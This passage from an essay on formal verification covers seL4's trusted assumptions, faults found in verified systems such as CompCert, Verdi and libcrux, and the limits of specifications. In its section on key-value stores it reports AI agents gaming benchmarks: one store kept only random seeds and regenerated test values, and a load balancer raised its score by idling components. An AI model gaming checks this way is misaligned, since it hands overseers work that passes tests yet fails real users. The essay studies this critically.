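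With a list like this, a sceptic can examine a few hundred lines of assembly, the boot code and the hardware instead of searching 10,000 lines of kernel code for possible faults. The seL4 project's record suggests that these are the right places to look. The project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including its assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the developers' own account, though the code is open and others have used it for more than a decade.

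### Which seL4?

The compiler is the only thing Klein and colleagues took for granted in 2009 that no longer has to be trusted at all, and that is true only on two families of processor. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists these as 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. On 64-bit Arm, the last security proof was still missing in March 2026, but the company Proofcraft has since finished it, according to the announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. The table shows the most that anyone has proved for each type of processor.

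| Processor | C code meets specification | Binary matches C code | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, without the fast path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes, without the fast path | No | No | No |

The fast path is an optimised route for common messages between programs. All the proofs are for a single processor core, although most current processors have several. A version of seL4 with better control over how programs share processor time is also still unverified. seL4's *Development Roadmap* gives the third quarter of 2027 as the expected date for the proof about that version's C code.

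Even within a row, the proofs depend on the board and the settings. The full set for 32-bit Arm is for the Sabre Lite board with floating-point support switched off. Another 32-bit Arm configuration, with floating point switched on, has only the proof about the C code. Klein (2025), in *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*, lists nearly thirty platforms that run seL4, while the published list of verified configurations covers seven. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns users that downloading seL4 does not give them a verified kernel, and that a system built on a verified configuration can still be insecure if its designers set the permissions wrongly.

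### From the kernel to the processor

Klein and colleagues attributed their assumptions to limited resources rather than to a limit of the method. A project from October 2026 supports this view. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved a theorem about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, starting from the bytes of the compiled program. They used the official formal model of a RISC-V core, which describes the separate stages of executing an instruction, and added their own models of shared memory, a disk controller and other devices. The theorem covers assembly code, boot code, the TLB, virtual memory and direct memory access, so five of seL4's seven assumptions had to be proved. It also covers eight cores running at once and power failures at any moment.

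One of its consequences is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. A system that never printed anything would also comply. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 in an emulator shows that it does respond. They did not prove confidentiality, so side channels are not at issue.

AI agents helped to write the proof, which has about 1.6 million lines, and the project took 102 days. The original seL4 proof had 200,000 lines and took years, so the effort of proof is becoming a weaker reason to leave boot code or assembly in the trusted base.

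The proof still depends on the model of the processor being correct, and such models can contain errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model, as well as 11 in xv6. Their model of shared memory also assumes that each core's writes take effect in order. The RISC-V standard also permits chips that reorder writes, and the theorem does not cover xv6 on those chips.

Heiser similarly notes that seL4's proofs now connect to formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instructions, but that nothing guarantees that the processors people buy obey those descriptions. The next step down is to prove that a circuit design obeys such a description. *Comprehensive Formal Verification* (2025) does this for a processor with CHERI, a set of extra instructions that make the hardware check what each pointer may access. CHERI's guarantees hold only if the circuit performs those checks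 correctly.

Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, joined such a step to all those above it. Their system controls a light bulb over a network. They represented the application, the device drivers, the compiler and a RISC-V processor as one mathematical object in the proof assistant Coq, and proved a single theorem about it. The processor works on several instructions at once, in four stages, so part of the proof shows that the result is the same as if it executed them one at a time.

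They wanted to rule out mismatches between layers. A compiler's developers and a processor's designers may work carefully and still understand an instruction differently, and separate proofs about the compiler and the processor would not reveal this. If both proofs use the same formal description of the instructions, the misunderstanding will prevent one of them from being finished. The description also no longer has to be trusted, because the final theorem relates the circuit's behaviour directly to the light bulb's specification. An error in the description could still make the work harder.

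MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* describes the coverage as "everything digital". Achieving this required a simple system, which runs one small program on one simple processor, whereas seL4 runs in mass-produced electric cars. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (2024), covers all the software on a demonstration computer. The statement of its theorem depends on no programming language except machine language.

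### A board described by four entries

Someone who programs a pump controller on a cheap circuit board cannot feasibly prove the program correct down to the circuit. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) takes the more modest approach of verifying the program against a short description of the board. It deals with programmable logic controllers, small computers that read sensors and operate valves, motors and alarms. The open-source tools for verifying such programs treat integers as practically unlimited, but on an Arduino Uno an integer has 16 bits and cannot exceed 32,767.

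In their main example, a sensor reports the level in a tank as a number from 0 to 1,023. The program multiplies the reading by 100, converts the result to a percentage, and sounds an alarm at 80 per cent. With 32-bit integers, their tool proves that the alarm always sounds when it should. With 16-bit integers, it finds a counterexample. At a reading of 898 the tank is about 88 per cent full, but the product, 89,800, wraps round to 24,264, and the program calculates a level of 23 per cent. The alarm can never sound on this board, because the product cannot exceed 32,767, which corresponds to a level of 32 per cent.

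A model needs the right input ranges as well as the right integer size. Dantas and colleagues checked 123 programs by other people for 16-bit overflow, and the tool reported faults in 54 of them, all false alarms. In a typical case, a program subtracts 5 from an input, which overflows if the input is −32,764, but no sensor on the board can deliver that number. Once the model also limited inputs to their real range, 0 to 1,023, all 54 reports disappeared. This did not prove those programs safe. The tool proved that 32 of the 123 programs cannot overflow, and its results for the other 91 were inconclusive.

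The description of a board, H, has four entries: the size of its integers, the resolution of its sensor inputs, the resolution of its outputs, and a map that tells the tool which variables are inputs and outputs. The central theorem is that if H correctly captures the integer size and the range of every input, then

Reach(device) ⊆ Reach(model),

where Reach stands for the set of states that a system can get into. A safety property that holds in every state of the model then holds in every state of the device. The model may include states that never occur on the device, which can only cause false alarms or a failure to reach a verdict. It must not leave out any that do occur.

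The theorem's "if" contains a bridging assumption that could be false. Dantas and colleagues treated every integer input as a reading from a sensor of this kind. If an input instead came from a finer sensor or over a network, the program might receive the number that the tool ruled out as impossible. They acknowledge that a wrong range would make the method unsound. They have not yet run the programs on physical boards, so nobody has seen the tank alarm fail at 898.

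### Where the circuit meets silicon

For the Arduino, the last formal description is a list of four entries, and for the light bulb it is a complete circuit design. Several steps between that design and a working lamp fall outside the theorem. Software translates the design into other hardware languages, and further tools turn it into settings for a configurable chip. People could verify these tools too, as they have verified compilers, but someone would still have to claim that the physical chip behaves like the circuit in the model.

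The model gives each wire a 0 or a 1 at every tick of a clock, but a real wire has a voltage that takes time to rise or fall, so the model matches the chip only if the voltages settle before the next tick. Running the chip faster than its makers intended can break this match, even though the circuit design and the proof stay the same. Heat and radiation can also break it. A more detailed model could include the voltages and their timing, but its figures would come from measurements of real transistors. The seL4 developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, to be "validated by other means". For a chip, this means testing samples at different speeds and temperatures and counting how often they fail.

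Proofs can still make the remaining assumption easier to check. Suppose a computer stores three copies of every bit and reads the value that at least two of them share. It is easy to prove that the result is correct if no more than one copy has changed. The proof then has to assume only that cosmic rays never flip two copies of the same bit between one correction and the next, instead of the false assumption that they never flip a bit. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in that time, independently of the others, the chance of losing the bit is about three in a trillion. Whether the copies change independently depends on the chip, because a single particle might hit two neighbouring cells. Engineers would have to find out how far apart the copies need to be, for example by putting the memory in a particle beam and counting the errors.

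## Which faults have been found in systems that were proved correct?

The seL4 developers' list of assumptions shows where a verified system could fail. Several people have searched verified systems for actual faults, some by reading code for months and others by running programs on millions of strange inputs.

### Three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of its data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers keep the copies consistent by following a protocol, a set of rules about which messages to exchange. Programmers often make mistakes when they implement such protocols, and the developers of all three systems had machine-checked proofs that their servers contained no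 such mistakes.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications, and tested the servers with a tool that duplicates network packets, delivers them out of order and makes disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in total.

| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
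| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the proved part of Verdi to the network and the disk. One of its bugs was in how it received requests. Clients sent them over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but does not mark where one message ends and the next begins. The operating system may therefore deliver the first 1,400 bytes of a 2,000-byte request and the rest a moment later. Verdi's server read from the network once, treated the result as a complete request, failed to decode it and crashed. The proof assumed that each request arrives whole, so it could not reveal the bug. The fix is to collect incoming bytes until the request is complete. Short requests usually arrive in one piece, so someone could use the server for a long time without noticing that this bridging assumption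 was false.

Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make a server crash or hang. Others lost or corrupted data. For example, Verdi saved a snapshot of its state every 1,000 events, but it emptied the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed both.

One of the 11 is hard to classify. When a server has been offline, another server lists the requests it missed, using a function that the proof assistant Coq generated from verified source code. The function calls itself once for every missed request, and each call uses more of a memory area called the stack. If more than 500,000 requests are missing, the stack overflows and the healthy server crashes. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim bugs, because the limited stack belongs to the environment in which the proved code runs. But the code that crashed came from a verified source, and it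 is correct on a machine with unlimited memory, just as the adding program was correct for unlimited numbers.

The bugs in the tools could have made a proof worthless without anyone noticing. IronFleet's build program read only the first message in the verifier's report, which gives the number of errors, and ignored a later message that reports a prover crash. When the prover crashed, it found no errors, so the build program accepted whatever it was checking, even a program that asserted a falsehood. The prover in the IronFleet package did crash, because someone had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

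The developers confirmed every problem but disputed whether one was a bug. IronFleet's specification does not require a server to carry out each request only once. Networks sometimes duplicate packets, so a server that meets the specification might add 1 to a counter twice for a single request. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server so that it no longer filtered out duplicates, and the altered version still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew about this and that, as they understand it, the consistency property they proved does not include such a requirement. The original server did filter out duplicates, so its users would not have seen this error.

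Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bug in the protocols that had been proved correct. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems that companies use in production, and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems are larger, have more features and have had far more users to report problems.

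### CompCert and ten other compilers

A fairer comparison would put verified and unverified programs through the same test, which is possible with compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. The method works only if the C standard gives every test program exactly one meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of operation whose effect the standard leaves undefined and 52 for which it permits several results.

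Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

That includes CompCert, whose developers had proved that its translation preserves the meaning of programs. One of the functions it got wrong returns the value of

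−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1, but the version compiled by CompCert returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which was unverified at the time. The front end turns the text of a C program into the form from which the proof starts. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover the faulty conversions between number types.

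Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for an offset, so the offset must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. The model left out this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432. CompCert's developers had relied on the assembler, the program that encodes the instructions, to reject numbers that do not fit, and it did. The unproved assumption was true in this case, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

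Yang and colleagues found no wrong translations in CompCert's middle end, the stage that rearranges a program to make it faster, though they found such errors in all the other compilers they tested. By early 2011, the version of CompCert then in development was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith had found no wrong translations in any stage, after about six years of processor time. GCC and LLVM are much bigger than CompCert and so have more room for errors, but size cannot fully explain the difference, because TCC, the Tiny C Compiler, also had errors. The main gap in the evidence is that Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the tests could not have exposed mistakes in how CompCert handles them.

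### A hundred million runs of lean-zip

By April 2026 ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. They used Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. According to one of the main theorems, compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, at every compression level, provided that

data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024

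The theorem applies only to data smaller than one gigabyte. It also applies only to files that lean-zip compressed itself, a restriction that is easier to overlook, so it doesn't cover a file that an attacker would construct by hand.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent, Claude, spent a weekend searching for such files. The author first removed all theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to look for faults. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times. Claude found two faults.

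The more serious fault is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and it calculates that sum in 64-bit arithmetic. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then tries to read up to n bytes into a 23-byte space and can overwrite whatever comes after it. A 156-byte archive can trigger this if its header gives the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1. This is the same kind of mistake as the one in binary search. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point contained it.

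The other fault is in lean-zip's own archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. It takes the size from the header and requests that much memory without checking how big the file really is. A tiny file whose header gives a size of several exabytes therefore makes the program run out of memory and stop.

Claude found no memory error in the rest of lean-zip. This is impressive for a compression program, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem than one might expect from the number of runs. The fuzzers and their companion tools detect crashes and memory errors, so they would probably have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong data without either. Claude also attributed the absence of memory errors largely to Lean's type system, which gives much the same protection to Lean programs that nobody has proved correct.

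### The libcrux dispute

The fourth case is a dispute between Cryspen, which develops libcrux, a cryptographic library written in the programming language Rust, and its critic Symbolic Software. In *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Symbolic Software objected to Cryspen's advertising, which promised "the highest level of assurance". *Verification Theatre* (2026), by Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs.

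Nine of the thirteen faults are in unverified code. One of them caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging system Signal. Another is an overflow in hpke-rs, which numbers its messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages the counter returns to zero, and the library reuses numbers that must never occur twice. A third concerns ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. In its smallest version, a verifier must reject a signature if any number in one part of it reaches 130,994. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) explains that libcrux compared these numbers with 262,066 instead. The signature format cannot represent any number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. Cryspen corrected it in March 2026.

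The other four are in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (CE Labs is Cryspen) describes three of them, all in the material about ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys. ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, one multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Rounding means adding half the divisor before dividing and dropping the remainder, so the formula is

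⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That is half of 3,329, rounded down, and would be right for shortening, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1, the specification expands 0 to 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software writes that the specification and the standard disagree on every input. This is true for four of the five values of d it lists, but for d = 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs. The Rust code in libcrux used the correct formula throughout.

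The specification of encryption contained a worse mistake. ML-KEM converts polynomials into a representation in which they are quick to multiply, and must convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification left out the conversion back, but the Rust code was again correct.

The third fault is a false lemma (an auxiliary statement within a proof) that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into one bit. Someone had apparently copied the lemma from the one-bit case and not changed the 1 to a 12. A proof checker should reject this, but Cryspen's default build settings accepted slow proofs without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that switched the checking on. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the file as fully verified.

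The last of the four faults is in the model of an Intel multiplication instruction, which defines the product of x and y as x times x. The real processor multiplies correctly, so no user could get a wrong signature from this. Symbolic Software argues that the fault would still ruin the proofs, because a prover that starts from false premises would accept incorrect code. That seems too strong, because the settings hide the definition from the prover. The prover instead uses separate, unproved statements about the instruction, which by Symbolic Software's own account describe true multiplication. But if somebody later exposed the definition in a proof, it would contradict those statements, and one can prove anything from a contradiction.

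Cryspen's main reply came before Kobeissi had reported any of these four. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and invited people to look for some. He added that the repository documents which parts have proofs, and that libcrux is a young library in pre-release. (He later said of Cryspen's security notices, in a remark to The Register quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, "we did not do great with these advisories".)

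Bhargavan also describes the faults found in an older library, HACL\*, during nine years of use in products such as Firefox and Linux. The library consists of about 135,000 lines generated from verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code.

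The two HACL\* errors differ from those in libcrux because the HACL\* proofs tied the code to the specification, so correcting one meant changing the other. In libcrux the code was right and the specification wrong, which was possible only because nobody had checked a proof that they agree. The Rust code computes a different function from the one in the specification, so an attempt to complete the proof would have failed and exposed the error, although Symbolic Software writes that even completed proofs would have shown the implementation correct against the wrong definition. The first three of the four faults are therefore evidence against calling code verified when nobody has run the proofs, but they don't show that a proof somebody did run can mislead. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, though that code has clearer documentation and proofs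 that run automatically.

Symbolic Software has a commercial interest because it publishes hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs. That is a reason to discount some of its adjectives, and perhaps its decision to call a wrong definition in a proof file a vulnerability. The faults themselves are no more doubtful because of this interest, since any reader can check that 1,664 divided by 2 is 832.

### From Rust to the proof

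Kobeissi's next paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), examines whether the proofs would be about the right program even if Cryspen ran them all. Cryspen's developers write programs in Rust, and a tool called hax translates them in 35 steps into F\*, the language used for the proofs. No one has proved that this translation preserves a program's meaning. Kobeissi wrote five small cryptographic programs to demonstrate what can go wrong.

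In one demonstration, a program for the signature scheme Ed25519 must set the top bit of a secret number to 0. Kobeissi's version sets it to 1, but an annotation makes the prover assume it is 0. Because of this contradiction, the prover accepts every later claim in the function. Another program implements the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of its data by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The program is correct, but hax's library does not define what a rotation does, so the proof would also succeed with 15, 11, 7 and 6. Ordinary tests against published examples would catch that mistake. In a third program, a sum can become too large for its variable. The F\* model treats this as an error that stops the program, but Rust programs compiled for release normally continue with a wrong number.

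*The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reports that F\* fully accepted these three programs and rejected the other two because of an unrelated limitation in F\*. It adds that hax does verify arithmetic and loops with a fixed number of rounds, and that one of the gaps can be repaired with one line. Kobeissi constructed all five examples, so they show that the toolchain can miss such faults, but not that libcrux contains them. The Ed25519 example also requires a developer to write down a false assumption, which a reviewer could find by searching for the annotation.

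### Where the faults lie

The table counts the faults from all four cases but leaves out Kobeissi's five demonstrations and a few CompCert crashes whose location Yang and colleagues do not give.

| Systems | Unproved code and tools | Specifications, models and proof texts | Proved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 2 | 0 | 0 |
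| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are less surprising than they look, because any failure that contradicts a proved conclusion must come from a false assumption or a defective proof. Whoever classifies the faults can therefore always attribute the failure to one of these, as with Verdi's stack. The zeros would mean little if verified systems failed as often as others and their failures were just classified differently. The best evidence that they fail less often is the comparison of compilers, in which Csmith found errors in every other compiler's middle end but not in CompCert's.

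The first column shows that the faulty code was mostly in a thin layer next to the proved part, not in the operating system or the core of the prover, although the proofs depend on those too. Nobody could have discovered this by logic alone. Fonseca and colleagues put this layer at a few hundred lines in a typical system. Their tests of the layer, the specifications and the tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. They admit that they concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere. The Lean runtime, which is further down, did contain a fault.

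The numbers come from three prototypes, one compiler, one compression program and two libraries from the same company, which are too few to give a fault rate for verified software in general. The people who searched for faults also had different motives. A critic reports every fault and has little reason to count the files in which he found none, while a developer who describes nine good years has the opposite incentive. Most bugs are in unverified code according to both accounts of Cryspen's work, and this agreement is more persuasive than either account alone.

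*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) examined two collections of short programming problems with formal specifications, which researchers use to test AI systems. It found defects in 16 of 189 specifications in one collection and 18 of 161 in the other, or about one in ten. Trying the specifications on the examples supplied with the problems revealed most of these defects. Developers may take more care over a specification that protects a product than over one written for a benchmark.

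AI is quickly increasing the number of verified systems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and bugs found along the way that had gone undetected for years. The proofs rule out crashes for 239 particular ways of calling those libraries. They apply only to inputs under 64 MB and to a model of the processor and of Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The developers of Verified Garbage (2026), an AI-written cryptographic library, tell users that people must review its specifications by hand but need not review the code or the proofs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's code. The proofs run to about 6.5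 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. Judging by the earlier searches, the first places to look for faults are those 26,000 lines and the code that connects the proved part to everything else.

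## What can be wrong with the proof, or with the statement it proves?

Anyone who relies on a verified program has to trust its specification, and even a one-line specification can be wrong. Suppose the specification of a sorting program consists of a single condition:

if i < j, then out[i] ≤ out[j].

A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no two entries in the wrong order. A proof checker would be right to accept a proof of this, since the theorem is true.

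The specification doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, and this requirement is also easy to state incorrectly. If we require only the same length, a program can return a list of zeros. If we require every number in the input to occur in the output and vice versa, a program can turn 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2, 2. We need to require that every number occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

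A similar problem appeared in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 12,504 formal specifications for testing whether AI models can write programs together with proofs. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample by hand and found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions. In some cases an AI model had dropped a condition while translating from another language, and in others the human author had left it out.

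*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications in Lean, lists 80 faulty ones. One has a misplaced condition, so an empty list satisfies it. Another never requires the digits of a binary number to be 0 or 1. A third lacks a pair of brackets, which makes the conditions on when it applies contradictory, so every program satisfies it. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports a subtler error. An AI model had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor but only required that they not both be even, so its specification accepts 3 and 6.

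Errors that make a specification too weak are more dangerous than errors that make it too strict. If a specification rules out correct programs, somebody will probably notice when the proof cannot be finished, but if it allows incorrect ones, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again. With assumptions about the input, the more dangerous error is to include too many, because the proof still succeeds but the theorem covers fewer inputs. A missing assumption is easier to notice. In one *Verus-SpecGym* problem, the models left out a promise that all but at most one of a set of rectangles share a point. Without that promise, nobody could prove a correct program correct, so the omission would be discovered.

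Specifications that are too weak seem to be a bigger problem than trivial ones, which require nothing. *Re:Form* (2025) analyses 115 failures in AI-written specifications and proofs. Of these, 60 involved specifications that were too weak, only 4 involved trivial ones, and the other 51 could not be verified. A weak specification is also harder to spot by reading than a trivial one, because it still requires something.

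One can test a specification by trying to satisfy it with wrong programs. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI agent wrote twenty candidate programs against the specification of one repair to Django, a framework for building websites. An earlier version of that specification had accepted two wrong programs. Both used information that a real program could get only by an extra database query, but the specification let them use it without one. Forbidding those two pieces of information would have left others available, so the better remedy was to make it impossible to express any reading of data that skips the required query. Such tests can reveal that a specification is too weak, but twenty failed attempts do not prove that it is strong enough.

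### Three gaps

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, place these errors in a general scheme. A developer or an AI agent revises an implementation P until an evaluator E accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass.

Here R is the stated requirements, which stand in for I, what the people concerned want. M is a model of the environment in which P will run, and it stands in for W, the real world. E may be a set of tests, a review or a proof checker.

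In this notation, the requirement gap lies between R and I, and the model gap lies between M and W. Krentsel and colleagues add an *evaluation gap*, which exists when E accepts P although P violates R in some situation that M allows. Tests usually leave an evaluation gap because they cover only some of the situations that M allows. A sound proof that P satisfies R in all of them closes this gap, but it cannot close the other two, because neither I nor W occurs in the theorem.

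Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world it is generally impossible for any other method to certify that those two gaps are closed. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, one would have to show that R permits exactly the behaviour that the people concerned would accept. They often cannot state their own standards in advance, and they discover some of them only when something happens. For example, a manager may not realise that refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid out its first four-figure one. Nor can anyone present these people with every possible case. A program that predicts their judgements doesn't help much, since it might match all their past decisions and still be wrong about the next.

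Their argument about the model gap is essentially the same regress as the one about the bridges over the Pregel, since a more detailed M is still a model. Testing P in the real world avoids the model, but some conditions, such as a large power failure, are too rare or dangerous to test. Others don't exist yet but will arise as hardware, workloads and attackers change.

### A key-value store that stored no values

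Their main example comes from a project several of them had worked on, described in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). The team had AI agents build key-value stores, which are databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The team chose this kind of system partly because its correctness seemed simple to check, since a read must return the value last written under that key.

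After about twelve rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times faster. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who inspected the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The benchmark computes each test value from the key and a small seed, so the agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. The store passed every test because all the returned values were correct, but it would have been useless with a customer's real data.

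A store that keeps only seeds is faster because it needs less memory. Liu and colleagues give an example specification with 250 million values of 100 bytes each, which take up 25 gigabytes, and a memory limit of 8 gigabytes. The same number of 16-byte seeds takes up 4 gigabytes. The seeds therefore all fit in memory, whereas a store that keeps the full values has to fetch some of them from a much slower disk.

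Krentsel and colleagues see both a model gap and a requirement gap in this case. The model gap is that the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones. The requirement gap is that nobody, including them, had written down that a store must store the values it receives.

The second diagnosis is doubtful. The printed example already requires a read to return the last value written. If that applies to arbitrary values, the agent's store violates it. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-byte values but only 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte seeds, so a store that keeps only a seed for each key cannot return every value that might be written. An attempt to prove the requirement for all values would have failed and exposed the trick. The agent may have worked from an earlier version of the requirements, but with the printed ones, unpredictable test values would have been enough to expose the trick. Liu and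 colleagues' first remedy was to put hidden randomness into the values.

Other cases are better examples of a requirement gap. Liu and colleagues specified a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, and the agent's store used all of it while idle, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds of starting work. The human author had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free. Krentsel and colleagues also mention a program that had to balance work among the parts of an AI model and improved its score by sending no work to some of them. The score would have rewarded this even if the test conditions had been perfectly realistic.

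### Can the gaps ever be closed?

Krentsel and colleagues concede that their argument does not apply when people fix in advance both what they want and what counts as the world. Suppose people want an 8-bit adder only to return (x + y) mod 256. We can state this exactly in R and include all 65,536 pairs of inputs in M. This closes both gaps for this property, but not for the adder's speed or its behaviour in the heat.

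This is a real concession about the requirement, but a smaller one than it seems about the model, because the example also stipulates that the adder obeys fixed rules of Boolean logic. That avoids the gap between model and chip by leaving the physical chip out of the example. Someone who buys the chip still needs evidence that its voltages follow those rules. Mathematics is a clearer exception, since a theorem about whole numbers doesn't have to match a physical device. Even there, a mathematician can mistranslate a conjecture into formal language and prove the wrong statement.

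The argument is weakest for software between an adder and a company's refund policy. For decades, people have wanted decompressing a compressed file to give back the original, so for a compression program it matters little that intentions are partly unspoken and change over time. People can also understand a general rule, such as "the same numbers in ascending order", and endorse it without judging every case separately or building a predictor of their own judgement, a possibility that Krentsel and colleagues leave out.

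Such rules can still surprise the people who accepted them. Someone who sorts emails by date and then by sender usually expects each sender's emails to stay in order of date. A program can meet the full sorting specification and still shuffle them, because the specification doesn't determine the order of entries that count as equal. The argument therefore shows that people can agree to a rule and dislike some of what it allows. It doesn't show how large the gap is between what the rule requires and what people want, and for sorting, most users would consider it small.

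### Small kernels and independent checkers

A proof closes the evaluation gap only if it is valid. In proof assistants such as Lean, automatic tools, people and AI models may search for a proof by any method, but they must write it out as a complete formal proof for the *kernel*, a comparatively small program that checks every step. For instance, if a step goes from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", the kernel checks that both occurrences of A are the same statement. A mistake in the search tools normally leads to a proof that the kernel rejects, so users do not have to trust those tools.

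They do have to trust the kernel. A fault that makes a kernel accept a false theorem is called a *soundness bug*. One way to guard against it is to check the proof again with a kernel that other people wrote. A presentation by Lean's developers lists the official kernel, written in C++, and independent ones including nanoda, in Rust, and lean4lean, in Lean itself. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, one of them must be wrong. The Lean Kernel Arena runs these kernels on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many invalid ones they accept. People can also prove that parts of a kernel are correct. *Lean4Lean* describes such proofs for the lean4lean kernel, and the work led people to find and fix one soundness bug.

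If two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both accept only one false proof in a million. But checkers can share a mistake if one copies the other's design, and someone who knows the weaknesses of both can construct a false proof that both accept.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Both happened in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof he had produced with the help of AI. Two proof checkers, Lean and a week-old version of nanoda, accepted it.

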